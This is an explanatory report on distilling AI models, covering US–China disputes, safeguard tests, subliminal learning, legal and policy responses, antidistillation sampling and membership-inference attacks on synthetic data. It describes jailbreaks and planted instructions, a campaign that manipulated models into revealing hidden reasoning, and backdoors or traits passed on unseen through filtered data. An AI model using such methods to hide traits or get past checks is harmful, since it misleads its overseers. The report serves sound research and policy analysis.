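The restrictions on using Claude's answers can disappear once the answers have passed through a Chinese model. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was allowed because Kimi is an open model, but Thinking Machines could not have trained Inkling on Claude's or GPT's answers in this way. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned may have come from Claude.

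This resembles the chains of datasets and models on Hugging Face, where a permissive label can hide stricter terms on an earlier dataset or model. An important difference is that Anthropic's terms are a contract with its customers, and Thinking Machines made no promise to Anthropic about Kimi's answers. It is also very hard to tell whether any of Inkling came from Claude through two rounds of training, or how much. Sequoia, which invests in technology companies, concludes that American developers should have a lawful way to learn directly from American models.

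### Whether the safeguards are missing

Government tests have found weak safeguards in several models from the accused companies. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked on.

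More recent models have a mixed record of refusing harmful requests. CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when evaluators gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws and did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive tasks in the tests. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but that attackers with little skill could easily bypass its safeguards.

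These results support a warning about the models, but they don't show that distillation caused the weakness. A company that spent little on safety training would get similar results even if it had never used Claude. The models also differ in ways that distillation doesn't explain. Anthropic accuses both Zhipu and DeepSeek of copying Claude, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and planted instructions than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested.

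The comparison with American models also mixes two kinds of protection: safeguards trained into the model and outer filters added by the company that runs it. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' outer filters on, as they are for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The results fairly reflect what a user of each model faces, but some of the difference comes from releasing a model for anyone to run, which leaves the developer with no control over outer filters. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well the developer trained them. This applies whether or not the model learned from Claude.

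To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train two copies of one base model, one on a teacher model's answers and the other on human-written answers of similar quality. They would then give both the same safety training and compare their refusals. The government evaluations did not make this comparison, though Just Security refers to research suggesting that adversarial distillation can erode a model's safety training.

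Distillation can also add restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. The restrictions a student model ends up with depend heavily on what its developer wants.

A restricted model's safeguards might leave gaps in the knowledge of a model trained on its answers. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but did much worse than leading American models at attacking software. In 41 attempts it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters kept advanced hacking out of the answers that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could collect. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer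 filters, so they measured skills that paying customers could rarely see.

This explanation is plausible, but K3 may simply have been a weaker model, or Moonshot may have put less work into these skills. Zhipu's behavior is some evidence that filters matter. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Fable's cybersecurity answers because of that model's protections, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A filter on one teacher model is less useful if another teacher has the same skill. Withholding answers on a subject also doesn't guarantee that the new model will lack the ability, since Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

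### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on lists of numbers, and it picked up its teacher's preference for owls. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that appears unrelated to it.

The effect can persist after very strict filtering. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student model still sometimes came to prefer the teacher's favorite animal.

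A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this is possible. Suppose its liking for owls depends on a, and the number it writes is 2a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises its number by 0.2. A student that starts with the same a and b now has to raise its own number by 0.2. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so a rises by 0.08 and b by 0.04:

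2 × 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.2.

The student has acquired four-fifths of the teacher's change in *a*, although its training data never mentioned owls. In a model with a different starting point, the parameters that control numbers may be unrelated to owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for a single small training step. Write d for the teacher's change in parameters and J for a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student with the same starting point then moves in the direction JᵀJd, and

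d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student may not move toward the teacher's new parameters, but it cannot move away from them, whatever data it trains on.

Researchers have found similar patterns in real models, which have billions of parameters. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the teacher's trait. When the researchers removed that direction while generating the training data, the student no longer acquired the trait.

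The signal that passes on a trait may not be in any single list of numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers took lists from a small model without the trait and replaced the numbers with random draws, choosing each number as often as it had come first in the lists of a teacher with the trait. These artificial lists kept between 40% and 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared across the whole dataset. A filter that checks one answer at a time for forbidden content would not detect it.

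Subliminal learning can transmit capabilities and backdoors as well as favorite animals, according to experiments cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Backdoors are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In experiments with 30 favorite colors, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training often made the student more likely to prefer a color related to the teacher's favorite, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss the effect.

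Filtering a teacher model's answers therefore does not fully control what a student model learns from them. Even if a developer removes every dangerous passage and every mention of Claude, the student may still pick up dangerous tendencies or Claude's traits.

Subliminal learning probably explains little about Kimi or Qwen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, and Chinese companies start from their own models. The effect is a bigger concern when a company trains a new model on answers from an earlier version of the same model, or when many developers adapt the same open model and exchange data.

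The effect also seems to depend on the training method. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. With the model's default prompt, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% with the largest. When they trained all of the model's parameters, the effect disappeared. They call the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA, but they could not check which method OpenAI uses in the service where Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results.

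The problem can be fragile and still hard to detect. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same instruction, it chose the wolf 97.9% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time when the instruction called it Qwen. A developer who ran only the second test would have concluded that the student had no special preference for wolves.

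## How developers and governments respond to unauthorized distillation

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued anyone for breaking its terms on training competing models. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms, and suspected that developers held back for fear of losing.

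### What a developer could sue for

A contract claim works only against people who accepted the terms, so it would probably fail against buyers of transcripts, such as SenseTime. Even a claim against an account holder could fail, because some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves free to copy. A ban on competing may also conflict with antitrust law or public policy, so Henderson and Lemley expect it to do worse in court than a ban on harmful uses.

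Copyright binds everyone, but Claude's answers probably have no human author and therefore no copyright. A user's prompt may contain protected expression, but that belongs to the user. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) raises the same doubt about copyright in Anthropic's complaint against its Chinese rivals. In its 2024 terms, OpenAI also gave users any rights it had in the answers, and Anthropic did the same for users who complied with its terms. Someone who breaks Anthropic's terms therefore gets no rights from Anthropic, though Anthropic probably has no copyright in the answers anyway.

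Trade secret law prohibits using improper means to get valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Asking a public chatbot a question is hardly improper. But in Compulife v. Newman, a case about insurance quotes, a federal appeals court said that using a bot to collect more quotes than a person feasibly could may be improper, even though anyone could look up a few. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that a court could easily treat distillation the same way. The comparison is difficult because Compulife had a particular database to protect, and it is much less clear what secret a million of Claude's answers would constitute.

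The claim is stronger for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because developers deliberately withhold it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into revealing this reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain access to a database.

Van Buren v. United States (2021) makes a computer misuse claim harder. The Supreme Court held that the main federal hacking law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse access they already have. A paying customer who trains a model on the answers probably has not broken this law. A company that returns under false names after a ban is more exposed to liability, so the fake accounts matter more to this claim than the training does. The DMCA bans circumventing technical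 protections only when they protect copyrighted works, and the answers probably are not copyrighted.

The closest lawsuit to a distillation case so far is about a database. LawNext's *Fastcase files lawsuit against Alexi over alleged data misuse and trademark infringement* (2025) reports that the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi, a Canadian competitor, in November 2025 for breach of contract, trademark infringement and misuse of trade secrets. Fastcase says a 2021 license let Alexi use its data but not build a rival service with it. LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase wants the court to order the destruction of Alexi's model weights. Alexi denies any breach. Such an order would give Fastcase more than the authors who settled with Anthropic got, since Anthropic's models stayed in use. But Fastcase has a signed license and a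 defendant within reach of an American court, whereas a judgment against Moonshot or DeepSeek would be hard to enforce in China.

### Licenses that allow training

Some developers who publish their models' parameters also let others train on the models' answers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and expressly permits distillation. Meta's licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' answers to improve other companies' language models. From Llama 3.1 onward, Meta allowed this, provided that any resulting model that is distributed has a name beginning with "Llama".

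Under its 2024 terms for Gemma, Google claims no rights in the model's answers. But if someone trains another model on those answers to perform like Gemma, the contract treats that model as a derivative of Gemma and applies Gemma's use restrictions to it.

Such conditions may be hard to enforce against people who never accepted them. An open license works by permitting what copyright would otherwise forbid, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers a model's parameters, because an automated process sets them and they are mainly functional. Without copyright, the conditions bind at most the person who accepted them. A developer who found Llama's answers in a public dataset could probably train a new model on them and give it any name.

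### Controlling access

Since lawsuits help little, developers mainly try to keep collectors out by checking customers' identities and looking for unusual traffic. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and accounts with as much traffic as a large business. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to spot customers who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

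Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, collectors replaced them within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed its requests with unrelated ones. Identity checks don't stop customers from reselling their conversations, which Martindale (2026) calls an "elusive vector" in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

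Ordinary research can look much like distillation. Someone testing a model for bias may ask thousands of similar questions and grade every answer. Suppose one account in 1,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 95% of those accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. A company that banned every flagged account would lose more than ten honest customers for each distiller.

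Developers can also limit what every user sees. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Summaries are enough for most customers, but a programmer trying to work out why an answer is wrong can't see where the reasoning failed, and outside safety researchers lose evidence about how the model reached its decisions. The leaked Claude Code source showed that Anthropic's servers also silently add made-up tool definitions to some sessions.

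### Answers that teach less

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to make a model's answers bad training data while keeping them useful to readers. Their method steers the model toward tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The developer does not know which student a collector will train, so it uses a small stand-in:

1. The developer calculates which change to the stand-in's parameters would most increase its errors on a set of problems, and makes a second copy with a tiny change in that direction.
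2. As the teacher writes, both copies estimate the probability of every possible next token. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student toward the damage.
3. The teacher becomes more likely to choose such tokens.

If q is the original stand-in's probability for a token, q′ is the damaged copy's and ε is the size of the change, the token's score is

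Δ = (log q′ − log q)/ε.

In the simplest case, the teacher then replaces its own probability p with

p × e^(λΔ),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The developer sets λ, which controls how strongly the scores count. Suppose the teacher gives two possible words 60% and 40%, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. Their weights become about 0.36 and 0.66, so the second word's probability rises from 40% to about 64%. If both words were reasonable, the reader may not notice.

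In tests on mathematics problems, training on the teacher's answers made the student perform worse than it would have without them, while the teacher could still get 70% right. Making the answers more random had the same effect on the student, but only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The stand-in and the student came from different model families, so the method does not depend on guessing the exact student model.

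Customers still lose a lot of accuracy. Libon and colleagues report that the teacher's accuracy falls by about 20% when the student's falls by about 40%. The answers can also be visibly damaged. At a setting where the teacher got 71% of problems right, it began its answer to a question about a painter's sales with stray words such as "fiber" and a claim that it was not designed for sales calculations, then worked out the correct total. At a milder setting, where it got 82% right, another answer read almost normally.

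Visible damage to the answers also alerts the collector. The security agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of collected answers for signs of countermeasures, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) accounts for detectability in its own method. These defenses probably would not stop a determined company. Libon and colleagues show that small changes in what an attacker can do may change whether a defense is judged effective, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that further training can undo the protection.

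The agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers, which spares most customers. But customers flagged by mistake may be worse off than if the company had banned them, because they do not know that their answers are unreliable. A wrongly flagged researcher could publish test results that do not apply to the model most customers use.

### Distillation in safety frameworks

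Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the protections a model needs once it has dangerous abilities. The versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 deal mainly with outsiders who misuse the model or steal its parameters. A company that distils a model may do neither, since it can ask harmless questions and never access the parameters.

Anthropic has warned that dangerous abilities can spread "with many protections stripped out entirely", which comes close to describing distillation as a way for safeguards to fail. But the warning was in a post about its competitors and is not a commitment to account for this risk before releasing a model. It is unclear whether any developer formally does so.

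Counting it would be difficult. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim to resist distillation means little unless it specifies how many requests an attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the service lets them see and control. They warn that vague claims can falsely reassure regulators. A framework could include an estimate of what a student model would learn from as many answers as the developer's monitoring might miss. That number could be very large, judging by the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

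### NSTM-4 and later measures

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. It describes foreign companies, mainly in China, using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*. It commits the administration to telling American companies about "the tactics employed and actors involved", helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memorandum imposes no sanctions.

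NSTM-4 does not condemn the smaller-scale distillation that AI companies routinely do. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* (2026) points out that Kratsios distinguished it from these campaigns. He also wrote that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. "Strip" is inaccurate here, as it was in Anthropic's wording, because the new models never had those protections.

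The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June a presidential memorandum directed the defense secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on preventing the theft and copying of models, according to GovExec (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) sees a need to hurry because Chinese developers may be locking in gains just before AI begins to speed up AI research.

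A House committee approved a tougher measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 22 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify those who have carried out extraction attacks and would require a public list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add the listed companies to the Entity List, which bars American exporters from sending them controlled technology without a license. The president could also freeze their assets. Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that public evidence does not show how central distillation is to any one company. It welcomes the bill partly because the government would have to investigate this.

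The bill would allow the president to impose sanctions but not require it. Just Security defends this discretion because a threat the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. But it also allows the president to do nothing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved Entity List additions including DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Sanctions would also burden American companies, since cloud providers would have to screen customers and many companies have built products on Chinese open models. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

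### Comparing notes

Developers would catch more collectors by sharing what they know, because a collector that one company bans can move to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

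A developer could probably legally tell a competitor how to recognize a network of fake accounts, which is very different from a landlord telling a competitor what rent a tenant pays. Agreeing on which customers to refuse would be riskier, because a joint refusal to deal with a rival may be an illegal boycott. Just Security wants the antitrust agencies to issue a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, in which they said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats. Some senators went further and tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

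### Chips as leverage

Export controls on chips can limit distillation even if they don't mention it, because answers collected from a model are of little use without chips to train on them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that NSTM-4 needs a further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. So far, the US government has mostly justified its chip measures on other grounds. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that on 24 November the government added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data center operator Megaspeed to the Entity List because it suspected them of diverting AI chips to China.

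These measures may affect Chinese developers more than any rule about distillation. The Commerce Department introduced another rule in November, while American developers were also tightening access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Moonshot usually has a major release about every six months, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That estimate doesn't cover any further delay from losing Claude's answers. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models, Martindale reports.

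### Objecting to what they did themselves

AI companies have argued in court that training on other people's work without permission, including pirated books, was fair use. Critics ask why training on Claude's answers is any worse. In some ways it looks more defensible. Unlike a novelist, Anthropic probably does not own the text being copied. It also charges for access to Claude, whereas authors received nothing for the pirated copies until they sued. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies want to prevent others from doing to them what they did to everyone else. Meta, for example, refused to let Apple train its AI on data scraped from Facebook.

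The companies can reply that their customers broke a promise. Anyone who opens an account accepts its terms, while someone who scrapes a public web page usually hasn't agreed to any. This difference matters legally, but not much morally, since many website owners also say they don't want their sites scraped.

Accusing a company of fraud is a better reply, but the accusation applies only to how the company got the answers, not to what it learned from them, and it doesn't cover a company that bought access openly. Anthropic's settlement with authors is also an awkward precedent because it let Anthropic keep its models, and by the same logic Moonshot should pay for its fake accounts and keep Kimi.

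A developer could also point to Thomson Reuters v. Ross, in which ROSS lost largely because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. Kimi competes with Claude far more directly than Claude competes with most novels, which helps explain why distillation may do more commercial harm than training on books. But the case does not give Anthropic a copyright claim, because Thomson Reuters owned its headnotes and Anthropic does not own Claude's outputs.

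If distillation spreads dangerous abilities without safeguards, governments have a reason to stop it, regardless of who owns the answers or how the original developer behaved. This safety argument would be the best reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but researchers have not shown that distillation causes the weak safeguards in Chinese models. The argument also fits the companies' terms poorly, because those terms forbid even careful competitors to train on the companies' answers. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to restrict. A law aimed at safety could set the same requirements for every dangerous model, including those whose developers never used another company's answers.

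## Synthetic records made from private data

A hospital that makes synthetic records wants them to carry over only some of the information in the real ones, unlike a company distilling a model, which wants the student to learn as much as possible from the teacher's answers. Researchers should be able to learn from the synthetic records how long people with pneumonia usually stay, but not whether a particular neighbor was one of the patients.

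Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient. Of these patients, 30% are severely ill, and 60% of the severely ill stay longer than a week, compared with 10% of the others. A program that has learned these three numbers can write 1,000 new rows. About 300 will describe severely ill patients, about 180 of them with long stays, and about 70 of the other 700 will also have long stays. The hospital can share the new rows without asking patients for consent, because no row is a real patient's record.

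Real generators handle many more columns. IndHist, a simple one, counts how often each value appears in each column and fills in the columns separately, so it may produce a record of a newborn with arthritis. BayNet also learns which columns depend on which others. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to write rows and the other to tell them from real ones.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) quotes the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as arguing that generating synthetic data makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the original records are no longer there. The records are gone, but they shaped the generator, and one person's influence is sometimes visible in the output.

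### How an invented row can expose a real person

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a sample of the 1994 US census in which only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. The researchers trained CTGAN many times, with and without this person's record. The country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the record was included and in none when it was left out. Anyone who sees the country in the synthetic data can therefore tell that this person was in the original, even though the rows containing it were not the ones most similar to the person's record.

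A membership inference attack tests whether a given person's record was in a training set. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the data comes from an HIV clinic. Researchers also use these attacks as a general measure of leakage, because someone who cannot tell whether a record was used probably cannot recover its contents.

People with unusual records are generally the most exposed. One more patient with a broken wrist hardly changes what a generator learns about broken wrists, but the only patient with a rare disease is its only source of information about that disease. A large model can also memorize a record and reproduce it more or less exactly.

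Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, measured the risk with hospital records from Texas. Their attacker knows a patient's record, sees only the synthetic data, and has to decide whether the patient was in the original table. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker collects 10,000 similar records and trains several generators on samples of them, with and without the patient's record.
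2. The attacker produces synthetic data from each generator and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using simple summaries such as averages and counts.
3. The attacker runs the classifier on the data that the hospital released.

The researchers tried this on five patients chosen at random and five with unusual records, such as very high charges. Each table had 1,000 rows. They scored the attacker's advantage as

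advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. For the random patients the advantage was close to 0. For four of the five unusual patients it was above 0.2 with all three generators in at least one version of the attack, so the attacker was right more than 60% of the time. With CTGAN, one patient had almost no protection. The attacker's advantage was above 0.995, nearly the same as if the hospital had published the real table.

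The researchers could not predict which patients would be at risk, because this depended on the generator and the summaries the attacker used. Even IndHist, which ignores relationships between columns, exposed some people in the census data to an attack based on those relationships. A hospital that tests its synthetic data against one attack and finds no risk therefore learns little about whether a different attack would succeed.

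### Leaks from synthetic text

Hospitals also keep a lot of information in written notes. A developer can generate synthetic notes by training a language model further on real ones and prompting it to write more. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested what such text reveals about the training data, using movie reviews and news articles in place of private documents. They prepared 1,000 test passages, called "canaries", and put about half of them into the training data, 12 times each. They then tried to work out which ones had been included from the synthetic text alone.

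Their best attack counted pairs of neighboring words. If a canary's word pairs were slightly more common than expected in the synthetic text, the attack rated the canary as likely to be in the training data. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random passage from the training data than to a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The word-pair attack reached up to 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news, while an attack with access to the model itself reached 0.91 or more on both.

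Very little of the canaries' wording carried over into the synthetic text. In one test, with 50-word canaries repeated 16 times, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the model had been trained on it, and 28.0 when it had not. Longer runs of words rarely appeared, so someone checking the synthetic reviews for copied sentences would have found almost nothing. The model memorized very strange canaries best, but these did not leak the most through the synthetic text because the model seldom wrote anything like them.

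Google researchers have since found a much stronger attack. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, trained a model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries mixed in, and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the canaries than to similar passages absent from the first model's training data. The second model picks up small shifts across the whole dataset, much as a student model can pick up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers.

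The second model had seen only synthetic emails, but when given the first 50 tokens of a canary, it could sometimes complete the next ten. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume such data is safe to release. However, they had repeated each canary ten times, and most patients' records would not be repeated that often. They also found that releasing only synthetic data gives much better protection than releasing the model.

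Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, addressed repetition by using real records that appear only once. They targeted unusual records in four collections, including 604 hospital discharge summaries and 5,102 social-media posts about drug side effects. When they trained a small language model without privacy protection, the best attacks reached an AUC of about 0.8 on three of the four collections. When set to wrongly flag at most 5% of records outside the training data, these attacks identified 34% to 61% of the records in it.

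The result of a privacy test can depend heavily on which records it targets. The discharge summaries seemed safer, with an AUC of 0.64, when the researchers defined "unusual" records by their text as a whole. When they instead targeted records with rare combinations of diagnoses, which belonged to patients with at least eight related conditions, the AUC rose to 0.77.

Some studies are more reassuring, such as *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data are privacy preserving*, a 2026 study of generated patient measurements. The claim in its title is plausible because a generator trained on more patients depends less on each one, but this does not guarantee privacy for the rare patients that Stadler and colleagues and Sun and colleagues targeted.

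### Why distance is a poor test

Companies that sell synthetic data often check its privacy by measuring how close it is to the real data, usually with a test called distance to closest record. For each synthetic row, the test finds the most similar row in the training data and measures how much the two differ. It does the same for a set of real records that were not used to train the generator. The synthetic data passes if its closest 5% of rows are no closer to the training data than the closest 5% of those real records.

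According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely entirely on such tests, and the European Commission used them to assess synthetic records of cancer patients. The tests are easy to run, and they detect a generator that mostly copies its training data. But they have much the same weakness as the plagiarism score that Blanchard used to defend chardet.

A distance test can miss a leak like the one involving the person from Holland. The census table has 15 columns, and the test gives them roughly equal weight. A synthetic row can list Holland as the country but differ from the real person in the other 14 columns, so it counts as distant. The test also measures the dataset as a whole rather than the risk to any one person.

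Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 datasets from three collections of records, using three older generators. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the test, yet membership attacks often worked well against them. In one of these seven, they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data instead of only the unusual ones. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. Tightening the test would not have helped, because attacks worked about as well on datasets that passed as on those that failed.

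Newer generators called diffusion models, which turn random noise into records step by step, had the same problem. The researchers used attacks from a 2025 competition, which *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes as the first to address complex tables made by these models. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test, but on most of them, an attacker with only the synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the members without wrongly labeling anyone a member.

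Deleting synthetic rows that match a real patient can weaken privacy instead of protecting it. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) explains that the gap left by a deleted row can reveal information. If a generator would normally produce a certain combination of age, sex and diagnosis dozens of times, and a large release does not contain it once, a reader can infer that a real patient has that combination.

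### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy starts from the person instead of the output. It compares what a program would release with a patient's record and what it would release without it, and requires the two to be nearly indistinguishable. (Near access-freeness applies a similar comparison to copyrighted works.) Let D and D′ be two tables that differ only in one person's data, M the program that turns a table into a release, and S any set of possible releases. M is differentially private if

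Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of tables and every S. The smaller ε is, the less the release can depend on any one person.

The definition allows the limit to fail with probability δ, which has to be very small. With 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, a program that published one random patient's complete file would satisfy the definition.

With δ = 0, it is easy to work out the most that an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the table, so the odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the release multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities, that of getting this release with the patient and that of getting it without. The definition caps this ratio at e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can rise to at most

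e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, or 73%. At ε = 8 it is 2,981/2,982, or 99.97%. The table also includes results for an attacker who initially thinks the chance is only 1%.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The limit applies to every patient, however unusual, and to every attack, including ones not yet invented. But a hospital that calls its data "differentially private" without giving ε has said very little, because at ε = 8 the guarantee allows an attacker to reach near certainty. Real attackers usually learn less than the limit allows, so a large ε can still be useful in practice, but the hospital then has to rely on tests instead of the proof.

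### Training a generator under the limit

Developers of large models mostly use a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, an unusual record may push the model's parameters very hard. DP-SGD changes each step in two ways. It shortens any push that exceeds a fixed length C, and it adds random noise to the total:

g = (1/B) · [Σ clip(∇L(θ; xᵢ), C) + noise], θ ← θ − ηg,

where B is the number of records in the step. If C is 1, a push of length 20 shrinks to 1, while a push of 0.5 stays as it is. The noise is large enough to hide whether any one record took part. Software adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to get the final ε.

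Once the model is trained, the hospital can generate as many rows as it likes without weakening the guarantee, as Ganev and De Cristofaro explain. But if it trains another model on the same patients, the privacy losses add up. Two releases with ε = 1 each are together as revealing as one with ε = 2, so an attacker's certainty could reach 88% instead of 73%.

Simpler generators add noise to counts. For a single count, the noise has an average size of about 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 patients with diabetes, but a count of three patients with a rare disease may come out as 13 or zero. Differential privacy has to hide small groups because the presence of one member would otherwise be obvious, so researchers who study rare diseases tend to lose the most accuracy.

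Stadler and colleagues measured the loss by training classifiers to predict a Texas patient's risk of dying, on a five-level scale, and then testing them on real patients. PrivBayes is a differentially private version of BayNet.

| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy with 1,000 patients | Accuracy with 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic records from BayNet | 68.0% | 68.9% |
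| Synthetic records from PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

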